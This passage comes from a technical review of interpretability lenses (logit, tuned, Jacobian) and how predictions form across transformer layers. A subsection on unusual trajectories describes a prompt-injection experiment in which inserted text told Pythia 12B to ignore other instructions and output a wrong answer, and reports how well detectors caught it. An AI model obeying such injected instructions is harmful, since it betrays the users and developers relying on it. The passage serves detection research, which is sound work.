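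The lens itself probably causes some of the gap. Qwen 3 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, and a readout that gives them all the same probability is at most 17.2 bits (log2 of 152,000) from the final output. A translator with every entry set to zero would produce that readout. The trained lens was 25 bits away, worse than a uniform guess, so its training was evidently incomplete. The tied models' lenses start out repeating the input token, so they had to change more in the same number of training steps.

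Incomplete training of the lens could also contribute to the late rise, because the lens would still have some of the logit lens's errors. These curves are weak evidence about how early Qwen 3's predictions form, and they can't be compared directly with Belrose and colleagues' curves for Pythia.

### Protein models: an early top choice and a late distribution

*From Words to Amino Acids* tested 26 protein models from seven families. Some of the models predict the next amino acid, and others fill in missing ones. The researchers trained a readout for each layer and tested it on 40 proteins. Agreement with the final top choice was often fairly high in the early layers and changed little through much of the network. The KL divergence also changed little at first, but fell clearly towards the end. In these models, the later layers mainly adjusted the probabilities without changing the top choice.

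The pattern didn't hold in the larger versions of ESM2, a widely used family of models that fill in missing amino acids, where top-1 agreement also rose most in the final layers. High early agreement is easier to reach in protein models than in language models because there are only about 20 amino acids to choose from. A layer that always predicts a common amino acid will be right much more often than a layer choosing among 50,000 tokens.

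The researchers also used each layer's decoded scores to predict the effects of mutations, and compared them with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments. In the largest ProGen2 models, which predict the next amino acid, performance changed little after about the middle layer. Performance rose more steadily in ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts family. In layer-skipping experiments, ProGen3's late layers did not become more redundant as the models got larger. This partly supports Wei and colleagues' claim that mixture-of-experts models use their later layers more, though ProGen2 and ProGen3 also differ in other ways.

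The predictions of ESM3, which takes in protein structure as well as sequence, improved almost not at all over the first 60% of its layers. In those layers, the model's internal vectors for a protein's sequence and structure were very similar, but they diverged in later layers. The researchers suggest that the early layers align the two kinds of input, and the later layers then do most of the computation for the prediction.

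### Narrower layers and added memory

Changing the architecture can make the middle layers' predictions shift more gradually. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained a 40-layer model with 2 billion parameters whose layers are wide at both ends and narrowest three quarters of the way up. The parts of the residual stream that a narrow layer doesn't use pass through unchanged.

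Wu and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the logit lens's distributions at adjacent layers. The divergence was lower in the middle of this model than in the middle of a constant-width model with the same number of parameters. In the last layers, the distribution changed rapidly as probability concentrated on the next word. This model also gave that word a higher probability than the constant-width model did through much of the early and middle network.

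Small changes between adjacent layers don't by themselves show that a model is approaching its final prediction, because a layer that makes no progress also produces a small change. The architecture may account for some of the reduction in the size of these changes, since a narrow layer can rewrite only part of the residual stream.

Other developers have added a memory that lets the model look up short phrases. A standard transformer may need several layers to combine the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person. In the Engram design from *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), the model uses the last two or three tokens to retrieve stored vectors, which it adds to the residual stream. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter version with this memory at layers 2 and 15 of 30, and removed enough experts to keep the total size the same.

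Under the logit lens, the model with memory was closer to its final output than the standard model was to its own, especially in the early layers. A separate comparison, which doesn't decode the vectors, measured whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar. By that measure, layer 5 of the model with memory most resembled about layer 12 of the standard model. *MeKi* (2026), whose model retrieves vectors from a memory at each layer, also reports lower KL than its baseline at every layer.

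In Zheng, Xia and colleagues' *Lngram* (2026), the model looks up patterns in its internal vectors instead of in the text. Its KL was higher than the standard model's at layer 1, but lower at most later layers. To test whether the memory could replace a layer, Zheng and colleagues compared a 23-layer version of their model with the standard 24-layer model. The 23-layer model averaged 52.1% on five tests, against 51.5% for the standard model. It scored lower on two of the tests, but one of those was MMLU, where both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

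This is more direct evidence of saved depth than a lower KL curve, which could also occur because the retrieved vectors are easier for the unembedding to decode. But it shows a saving of only one layer. The benefit may also be small for images. With the visual memory in *V-LUMEN* (2026), the Jensen–Shannon divergence in layers 19 to 26 was lower by 0.05 bits on one test and by less than 0.01 bits on another.

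### Models that repeat their layers

Training can make a looped model produce a usable prediction after every loop. Ouro-2.6B, for example, runs its 48 layers four times, and its training rewards accurate predictions at the end of each loop. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) used the logit lens to decode the model's predictions after each of the first three loops. The KL divergence to the final output was about 2.5, 0.7 and 0.1 bits, and after the third loop the top token matched the final one 92% of the time.

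Between those points, convergence was uneven. In the middle of a loop, the top decoded token matched the word the model eventually produced at only 1% to 7% of positions, compared with 64% to 71% at the loop ends. One layer before the final output, top-1 agreement was 71%, below the 92% reached one loop earlier. Wang and Reid explain that each loop converts its result into a form the unembedding can decode, and the next loop converts it back. The lens may therefore fail to decode a prediction that is still present in the model.

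Ouro also has a trained exit gate, which computes a probability of stopping after each loop. On ordinary text, the average probabilities of stopping after loops one to four were 3%, 14%, 34% and 49%. With these probabilities, the model would run an average of 3.3 of its four loops, which is most of its computation, even though it was designed for early exit.

Huginn, another looped model, repeats a core of four layers between two opening and two closing layers, and its training doesn't directly reward predictions from the middle of a run. Wang and Reid ran the core 16 times on eight prompts. The decoded top token matched the model's next word at 15% to 25% of positions for most of the repetitions, then at 63% after the closing layers. The lens's output can also depend on which of the four layers it decodes. In examples from *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), the first three layers of the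 eighth repetition gave mostly digits, while the fourth gave unrelated words such as "weekend" and "classrooms".

Researchers can test for convergence in a looped model without a readout by checking whether another repetition still changes the internal state. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) did this for Huginn and found that its states tend to approach fixed points, where further repetitions make no difference. Tokens in the same text reached this point after different numbers of repetitions, which had little relation to their position (a rank correlation of 0.14). This could help explain Huginn's flat curve under the logit lens, because any prediction decoded from the state stops changing once the state does.

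## When do later layers overturn a better prediction, or settle it only at the end?

Sometimes a model's final prediction is wrong even though an intermediate layer had a better one. The best-studied of these cases come from prompts that contain mistakes. Other predictions improve or settle only in late layers. In nostalgebraist's test of GPT-2, the correct word "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers, and Pythia 6.9B kept switching among the options on multiple-choice questions until late in the network.

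### Copying wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models a series of labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. Each prompt had one version with correct labels and another with the labels consistently swapped, so that every vegetable might be labelled "sport". They tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 datasets (on sentiment, hate speech and news topics, among others), using up to 40 examples per prompt.

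With 40 examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate when the examples' labels were wrong than when they were right. It was copying the pattern of wrong labels, not just making random errors. On datasets with more than two labels, it chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start.

The researchers then decoded each layer with the logit lens. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same for both kinds of prompt. At what they call the critical layers, the two curves parted. Accuracy tended to keep rising with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and in Llama 2 7B between layers 13 and 17. Halawi and colleagues call the decline overthinking, because the model would have been more accurate if it had stopped earlier. (The word now has a second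 meaning, used in *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), for models that reach a correct answer in their written reasoning and then argue themselves out of it.)

The table gives average accuracy over the 14 datasets when the researchers removed all the late layers, or only their attention or feed-forward sublayers. The standard errors are about 1.5 points.

| Model | Labels in the prompt | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late feed-forward |
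|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | wrong | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | wrong | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | wrong | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | correct | 54.2% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | correct | 61.7% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

The gain is large only in GPT-J, and in GPT-NeoX-20B it is smaller than the standard error. Even in GPT-J, removing the late layers recovers only about a third of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels, so the wrong labels also affect the early layers. Llama 2 7B gives better evidence that the effect is general, since its predictions at layer 19 were more accurate than its final ones on all 14 datasets.

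In GPT-J, removing late attention sublayers helped as much as removing whole layers, while removing late feed-forward sublayers hardly helped. The researchers therefore looked for individual attention heads that copy the wrong labels. They scored each head by how much of its attention went to the labels of earlier items of the same class, minus the average for the other classes. If the new item is "beet", a head that puts 60% of its attention on the labels of earlier vegetables, 10% on those of animals and 10% on those of sports scores 0.5. Heads with high scores first appeared around the critical layers.

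Removing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong labels by 38.9% on average, with little loss of accuracy on the correct prompts. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers had picked the heads using a toy dataset that was not among the 14 datasets tested, so they probably didn't choose heads to fit the result. When half of the labels were correct, the gap narrowed by only about 15% on average.

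This experiment changes the model's actual output, so it doesn't depend on the logit lens. The layer curves do depend on it, and Belrose and colleagues checked them with the tuned lens on three models that the logit lens decodes badly: BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B. With wrong labels, accuracy on SICK, a test of how the meanings of two sentences relate, peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. Poor decoding is therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

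### Converging on the output, moving away from the truth

Overthinking is compatible with smooth convergence, because predictions converge toward the model's final output, which can be wrong. Suppose a review is positive, and a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 at layer 16, 0.45 at layer 22 and 0.3 at the end, with the rest on "negative". Each step brings the prediction closer to the final output and further from the correct answer.

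The late layers may also be doing what training rewards, which is predicting how the text continues. If every vegetable so far has the label "sport", then "sport" is a sensible guess for the next vegetable's label, even though it is false. By that standard, the heads that copy wrong labels improve the prediction.

The early layers seem to use what the labels mean. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and kept the examples mislabeled, stopping early no longer beat chance on SST-2, a sentiment test.

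Halawi and colleagues also report some overthinking with correct labels, and say that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets. The averages in the table show no clear benefit, although the researchers cut the models at somewhat different layers for those averages.

### Counts that the model encodes but doesn't give

Counting letters is a simpler task with no misleading examples. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The answers to its 10,000 prompts, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Most models did little better than that, and the base Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" nearly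 every time.

To find out whether the models encoded the count, the researchers trained a linear classifier at each layer to recover it from the residual stream, and tested the classifiers on new words. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% at most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy in Qwen 2.5 3B stayed below 80%. Some of the information evidently gets lost between the two positions.

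Datta and colleagues then took about 100 prompts that a model got wrong and used the logit lens to track how far the probability of its wrong answer exceeded that of the correct one. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the feed-forward sublayer of the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention sublayer by 9 and its feed-forward sublayer by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last feed-forward sublayer accounted for almost all of the widening, at about 7.5 points. They conclude that these sublayers suppress a correct answer.

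A widening gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct answers is weak evidence that later layers overturn a better prediction. If the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.50 and the correct one's from 0.04 to 0.30, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.20 even though the correct answer has become much more likely. The researchers also selected prompts with wrong outputs, so the gap had to be above zero by the final layer. And a count that a trained classifier can recover may never have been the model's leading prediction.

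*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a clearer reversal. Asked how often "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times, Llama 3.2 3B answered "14". Under the logit lens, "14" was the top-ranked number at layers 22 and 23, and the correct "10" replaced it at layers 24 and 25. The feed-forward sublayer of layer 26 then returned "14" to the top, where it stayed. When commas separated the words, the model answered correctly.

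In Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "8", the top-ranked number changed from "12" to "8" at layer 14. The correct "10" stayed among the top five tokens but did not rank first, so one wrong answer replaced another. Removing the output of the layer 14 feed-forward sublayer changed the wrong answer, which shows that the sublayer matters, but not that it overrode a correct one. In all five models that Venkatesh tested, the lens showed no number as the top token until at least 75% of the way through the network.

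Venkatesh argues that the models had the right count throughout, because a linear probe could recover it almost perfectly at nearly every layer in the Llama models. But each extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that detected only the prompt's length would do just as well.

On factual questions, late layers sometimes replace a correct answer and sometimes fix a wrong one. Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, used the logit lens to score several given answers to each question at every layer. Asked what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name, one model came to rank "cats can't ask" highest at an intermediate layer but ended with "catnip". Another question was whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both tequila cocktails. "Yes" scored highest through almost all the layers, but the final layers switched to "not both drinks". Ranade counts this as a truthful answer overturned,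 but a gin and tonic contains no tequila, so the final answer was correct.

Ranade concludes that intermediate layers are not consistently more or less truthful than the last layer. A method that uses each question's trajectory to choose a layer and a type of correction increased how often the answer marked as true scored highest. The average gain was 12 percentage points across 15 models and three benchmarks. The method chooses among given answers, so the gain may not carry over to text that a model writes itself.

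### Neurons that change the confidence and not the word

A late layer can also change the whole distribution without overturning a prediction. Lad and colleagues described a final stage in which the output concentrates on fewer tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last feed-forward sublayer that mostly spread the probability out instead.

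These "entropy neurons" work through the final normalization:

1. The neuron adds a large amount to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding almost ignores. In the smallest GPT-2, about a dozen of the 768 directions are of this kind.
2. The vector gets longer, but the scores it would produce before normalization hardly change.
3. Normalization divides the vector by its new, larger scale, which shrinks all the scores by the same factor.

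In the three-word example, the final scores for "tea", "coffee" and "water" were 1.95, 0.69 and 0, which gave probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If an entropy neuron doubles the scale, the scores halve and the probabilities become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The order stays the same, so a model that always picks its top token still writes "tea", but one that samples would write "coffee" or "water" 48% of the time instead of 30%.

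This is one reason KL divergence can keep changing after top-1 agreement has reached its maximum. In the example, the top word already matches before the neuron acts, but the decoded distribution is still 0.11 bits from the final one.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed single neurons at their average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, both with the normalization scale free to respond and with it held constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In tests on 4,000 tokens, removing those in Llama 2 7B changed the output's entropy but rarely its top token.

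The neurons seem to work as a hedge. They make correct predictions slightly worse but limit the loss when the model assigns high probability to a wrong word. One of them is especially active on repeated text, where GPT-2 assigns very high probability to one next word. Holding that neuron's activation at its earlier average during the repetition reduced output entropy by up to 70%.

A second group, "token frequency neurons", raises or lowers each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This can change the chosen word when a rare and a common token are nearly tied, because their scores change by different amounts. In Pythia 410M, one such neuron lowers the scores of common tokens, which brings the output closer to the overall frequencies of words. The model evidently tends to overpredict common words relative to their frequency.

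### Unusual trajectories as a warning sign

If misleading prompts produce unusual trajectories, a developer could use that to detect the prompts. Belrose and colleagues tried this with prompt injection, an attack in which text from an untrusted source contains instructions for the model. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a message telling it to ignore other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

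For each prompt, they used the tuned lens to record the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to these trajectories, using only normal prompts. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random injected prompt a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

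The better detector had an AUROC of 1.00, after rounding, on five of the nine tasks, and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the other four. Results with the logit lens were lower on most tasks. Detection was nearly perfect where the attack worked best. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the attack reduced accuracy from 67% to zero, and the better detector's AUROC was 1.00. On SciQ, a science test, accuracy fell only from 96% to 63%, and the AUROC was 0.64.

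But a simpler method did about as well without using any trajectory. It measures how far the model's internal vector at the middle layer is from those of normal prompts. This baseline scored 1.00 on the same five tasks and on a sixth, and also did better on SciQ. The tuned lens was clearly ahead only on ARC-Challenge, another science test, with 0.81 against 0.57. Every attack also used the same sentence with a different wrong answer filled in, so the test is weak evidence about attacks with other wording.

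Other researchers have used trajectories to predict ordinary mistakes. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) recorded the spread of the decoded distribution at each layer and the rank of the token the model went on to produce. A classifier trained on these two measures predicted whether six models' answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.50 to 0.78. The tuned lens, available for three of the models, gave slightly worse predictions than the logit lens on both tests.

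The most useful individual features came from the last layer, but classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than those that used only the last. This doesn't show that the models had a better answer earlier and dropped it, because the earlier layers supply many more features and include the second-to-last layer, whose distribution can be close to the final one.

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, report higher scores, from 0.81 to 0.94 across three models and four benchmarks. At each layer, they decoded the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output, and measured the entropy of each. But the wrong answer can be text that the researchers supplied rather than text the model wrote. High entropy may then show that the model would have written something else, which is easier to detect than an error it makes itself.

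*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on ordinary text rather than questions, using 32,453 tokens of news, scientific abstracts, stories and social media posts. A score based on how the true next token's rank changed across layers predicted whether the model's next token was right with an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.78 for the model's final probability. However, computing the score requires knowing the true next token, so it can help analyse errors afterwards but can't be used to flag them in advance.

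### How often this happens in ordinary text

Most measurements on ordinary text count changes of any kind. For example, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports a high replacement rate for early top tokens, but few of those early guesses were worth keeping. Belrose and colleagues' perplexity curves show only each layer's net effect. If accuracy rises from 40% to 42% at some layer, that layer may have corrected the predictions for 2% of tokens and spoiled none, or corrected 12% and spoiled 10%.

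Rathi's figures allow a rough estimate of how often later layers overturn a correct prediction. Of the project's 36,323 tokens, some of them program code, 6,017 fell in a "late rise" group, where the true next token rose sharply in rank in the last quarter of the layers. The true token ranked first at some layer for 27.8% of this group, but the top token in the final output was correct for only 13.9%, even counting near-synonyms. If both figures cover the same tokens, the true token reached first place and lost it for at least 13.9% of the group. That is about 2% of all the tokens, before counting losses in the other groups. Some of these brief first-place rankings may be noise, because the model is small and the readout untrained.

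In a second test, Rathi stopped each prediction once the rank of the true token had stayed the same for five layers. The remaining layers would have improved or worsened the outcome 4.3% of the time. Many tokens never met this condition before the last layer, and stopping early skipped only 5.1% of the computation, so the test missed most of the places where a late change could occur.

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the most direct count of how often each layer turns a wrong token into the right one and how often it does the reverse. In the later layers, corrections increase more than losses and come to outnumber them. The paper studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, so the balance could differ in models that write from left to right.

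## What do middle layers hold that is not a next-token prediction?

KL divergence, top-1 agreement and prediction depth all compare a layer with the model's next token, but a layer can also do work that doesn't show in that token. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the next token is "edly", which is easy to predict because the model is copying. A readout trained on the next token could settle on "edly" early, and its KL curve would stay almost flat while the layers were still doing the arithmetic.

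The Jacobian lens gave different results at the same position. It first ranked "arithmetic" and "math" high, then "nine", then "seven", and switched to "edly" only in the final layers.

### How the Jacobian lens works

A Jacobian is a table of how sensitive each entry of an output is to a tiny change in each entry of an input. If raising one entry of a layer's vector by 0.01 raises an entry of the final vector by 0.02, the table's value for that pair is 2.

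Gurnee and colleagues computed this table for a layer's vector at position t and the final vector at position t′, where t′ is the same position or a later one. They then averaged over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t.

The decoded distribution is

q(l) = softmax( W · Norm( J(l) · h(l) ) ).

If J(l) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Each row of W · J(l) corresponds to one token and gives the direction in which changing the layer's vector most raises that token's score, on average, at the current position or a later one. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to how one text uses a concept and leaves a general tendency to produce the word.

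The tuned lens, by contrast, estimates what the model will output next, so it can give a different result from the Jacobian. Suppose, for example, that x and z are each +1 or −1 equally often, and they agree at 90% of positions. The lens decodes a vector that contains x, while z is stored at an earlier position. Later layers fetch z through attention and set the score of "tea" to 2z. The best linear prediction of that score from x is 1.6x, so a fitted lens would decode "tea" from x. But changing x alone doesn't change the score, so the Jacobian with respect to x is zero.

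This objection to regression, which *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* raised, can't be the whole explanation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average Jacobian equals the slope of a least-squares regression if the output depends only on the layer's vector and that vector is normally distributed. So the lenses must differ because real vectors aren't normally distributed, other positions matter, or the lenses have different targets.

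The target does seem to matter. According to the review, Jacobian lenses restricted to the current position recover intermediate concepts only slightly better than the logit lens, and most of the full lens's advantage comes from including later positions. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total sensitivity, and many of these pairs are close together. Building the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects improved its recovery of intermediate concepts.

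### From noise to concepts to the next token

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. Before about layer 38, the lens's output is mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, the lens often gives words that are neither in the input nor about to be output. In the last few layers, its output shifts to the next token.

Given the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", the model only counted to five. In the middle layers, the lens's top words included "halfway" and "done", which describe progress through the count and appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They also included "thoughts" and "consciousness", which relate to the instruction to introspect. In the final layers, the lens showed the next token instead.

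Averages over ordinary text follow the same pattern. The lens's accuracy at predicting the model's next token is near zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the middle, and jumps near the end. In the middle layers, the lens's top word also tends to stay the same from one position to the next, which we would not expect of a next-token prediction.

The early layers may look noisy because of the model itself or because the lens reads them poorly. Yan and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-8B support the second explanation, since the lens's linear approximation had the largest error far from the output. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence for a real boundary in the model, using a test that doesn't involve the lens. They replaced a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the weights. In early layers, the vector moved smoothly between its values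 for the two countries. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one value or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. This shows that the model's processing changes at that depth, but earlier layers might still hold content that a better lens could decode.

### Does the model use these concepts?

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing one token's direction with another's inside the model. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

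Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the concept. This makes it less likely that the concept swap changed the answer directly, as it could if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8".

These concepts occupy a small part of the vector. The researchers define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be built by adding a few token directions, typically no more than 25. (Barez and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a range of layers.) The part of a vector that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. The researchers found directions for intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each one into a J-space part and a much larger remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed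 the answer as intended 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. When they also kept the relevant J-space content from changing, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time.

Much ordinary prediction doesn't depend on this middle-layer content. Asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named García Márquez. When researchers swapped the model's internal representation of "Spanish" for "French", it named Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader test, they removed the ten strongest token directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while MMLU scores were essentially unchanged. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less than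 the answers to two-step questions. A curve averaged over ordinary text would therefore show little of what these layers contribute to harder questions.

Other content that affects the answer can lie outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied whether Llama 3.1 8B adopts a value shown to it in an arithmetic task. Changing a random direction within the J-space left the adoption rate at 46.7%. Also swapping the rest of the vector with that from a run with the opposite outcome reduced the rate to zero.

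### English words in the middle of other languages

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, using prompts whose input and output were both in languages other than English. In the middle layers, the English word for the answer often had a higher probability than the word the model went on to produce. They suggested that these layers represent concepts in a space closer to English than to other languages, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model translates everything into English first.

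Gurnee and colleagues added a causal test. They asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When they replaced the English words with "long" and "longer", the output changed to the Chinese word for "long".

The reviewer is more cautious, because the unembedding vectors for the English and Chinese words for "big" may point in similar directions, and English tokens may have longer vectors. If the two vectors share a direction, with length 1 for the Chinese word and 1.5 for the English one, a layer that holds 4 units of this concept gives the Chinese word a score of 4 and the English word a score of 6, although the concept belongs to neither language. The swap doesn't rule this out, because exchanging the English words would also exchange the shared direction. The reviewer expects models trained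 on a lot of Chinese to use a mixture of both languages.

### Words further ahead

A vector can also hold information about tokens beyond the next one. *Future Lens* (2023) trained readouts to predict several tokens ahead from a single vector in GPT-J. At some layers, the readouts matched the model's later predictions more than 48% of the time. Some of these matches may come from common phrases, since a readout that detects "New York" can learn in training that "City" often follows, even if the vector holds no information about "City".

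Rhyming verse gives stronger evidence that a model uses such information. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 ended the next line with "the coming fight". The Jacobian lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of that second line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". The planned last word affected the word before it, so the model was using its plan several tokens before writing the planned word. A next-token readout at the start of the line could correctly predict the next token without showing "fight".

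### Limits and attempts to replicate

The lens has one direction per token, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" but has no entry for "prompt injection". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that "black hole" and "black coffee" share a token, and that averaging the directions for two words would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. The lens also shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues add that they can't make sense of some of its output, that they drew the boundary with the final layers partly in hindsight, and that they don't know how the pattern depends on model size.

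Anthropic commissioned the review. The reviewer finds the evidence for stored intermediate concepts convincing but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. The reviewer and two colleagues also built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages. The results on multilingual prompts and typing errors replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because the setup had mistakes or the model was weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related directions. The layers also fell into four or five bands instead of three, and the bands were less distinct.

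Other work on open models is more limited. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online tool, shows "spiders" as the top entry when a Qwen model answers the question about legs. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that signals along the lens's directions persist across positions and contexts more than signals along random directions, which fits the persistence Gurnee and colleagues observed.

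A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens was the worst at predicting the next token, so this result contradicts their work less than the title suggests. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on tokens further ahead too, which is more serious because later outputs are part of its target. But neither test measured whether the lens finds intermediate concepts, and the lens averages over all later positions instead of predicting the token at a particular one.

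### What a converging trajectory leaves out

Fedzechkina and colleagues found, with their yes-or-no questions about pictures, that even a next-token trajectory retains some information that isn't needed for the answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they measured how well classifiers could recover the colour of the object in question. With eight colours, guessing would be right about 12% of the time. A classifier given the best layer's full vector was right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 62% for a classifier given only the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and 14% for one given only the final pair of scores.

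The final output contains more information about the picture than those two scores suggest. Using as many final-layer scores as there were in the trajectory again gave 85% accuracy on colour. The trajectory was better for estimating the number of other objects in the picture, with an average error of 1.13 objects against 1.27 for the final-layer scores. Both the trajectory and the final distribution therefore contain information about the picture that a single KL value per layer can't distinguish.

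This is consistent with the finding that next-token predictions converge smoothly on average. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens decode the same vectors, but the tuned lens can approach the final output steadily while the Jacobian lens shows unrelated concepts until the last few layers. The KL curve measures only how well a layer's vector predicts the model's final next-token distribution, not whether the whole vector has stopped changing or the model has finished computing at that position.

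The difference matters most for early exit. If "edly" is already certain at layer 30, stopping there gives the right token, but the model never computes "seven" at that position. This harms the rest of the text only if later positions need the result and can't work it out again. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had almost no effect on later tokens. Much of the late content may therefore serve only the position where it appears. But their texts were school mathematics problems with written-out solutions, and Gurnee and colleagues found that writing out the steps makes a model depend less on its internal intermediate results. A fairer test would stop the model early during a silent calculation and then ask for the answer.
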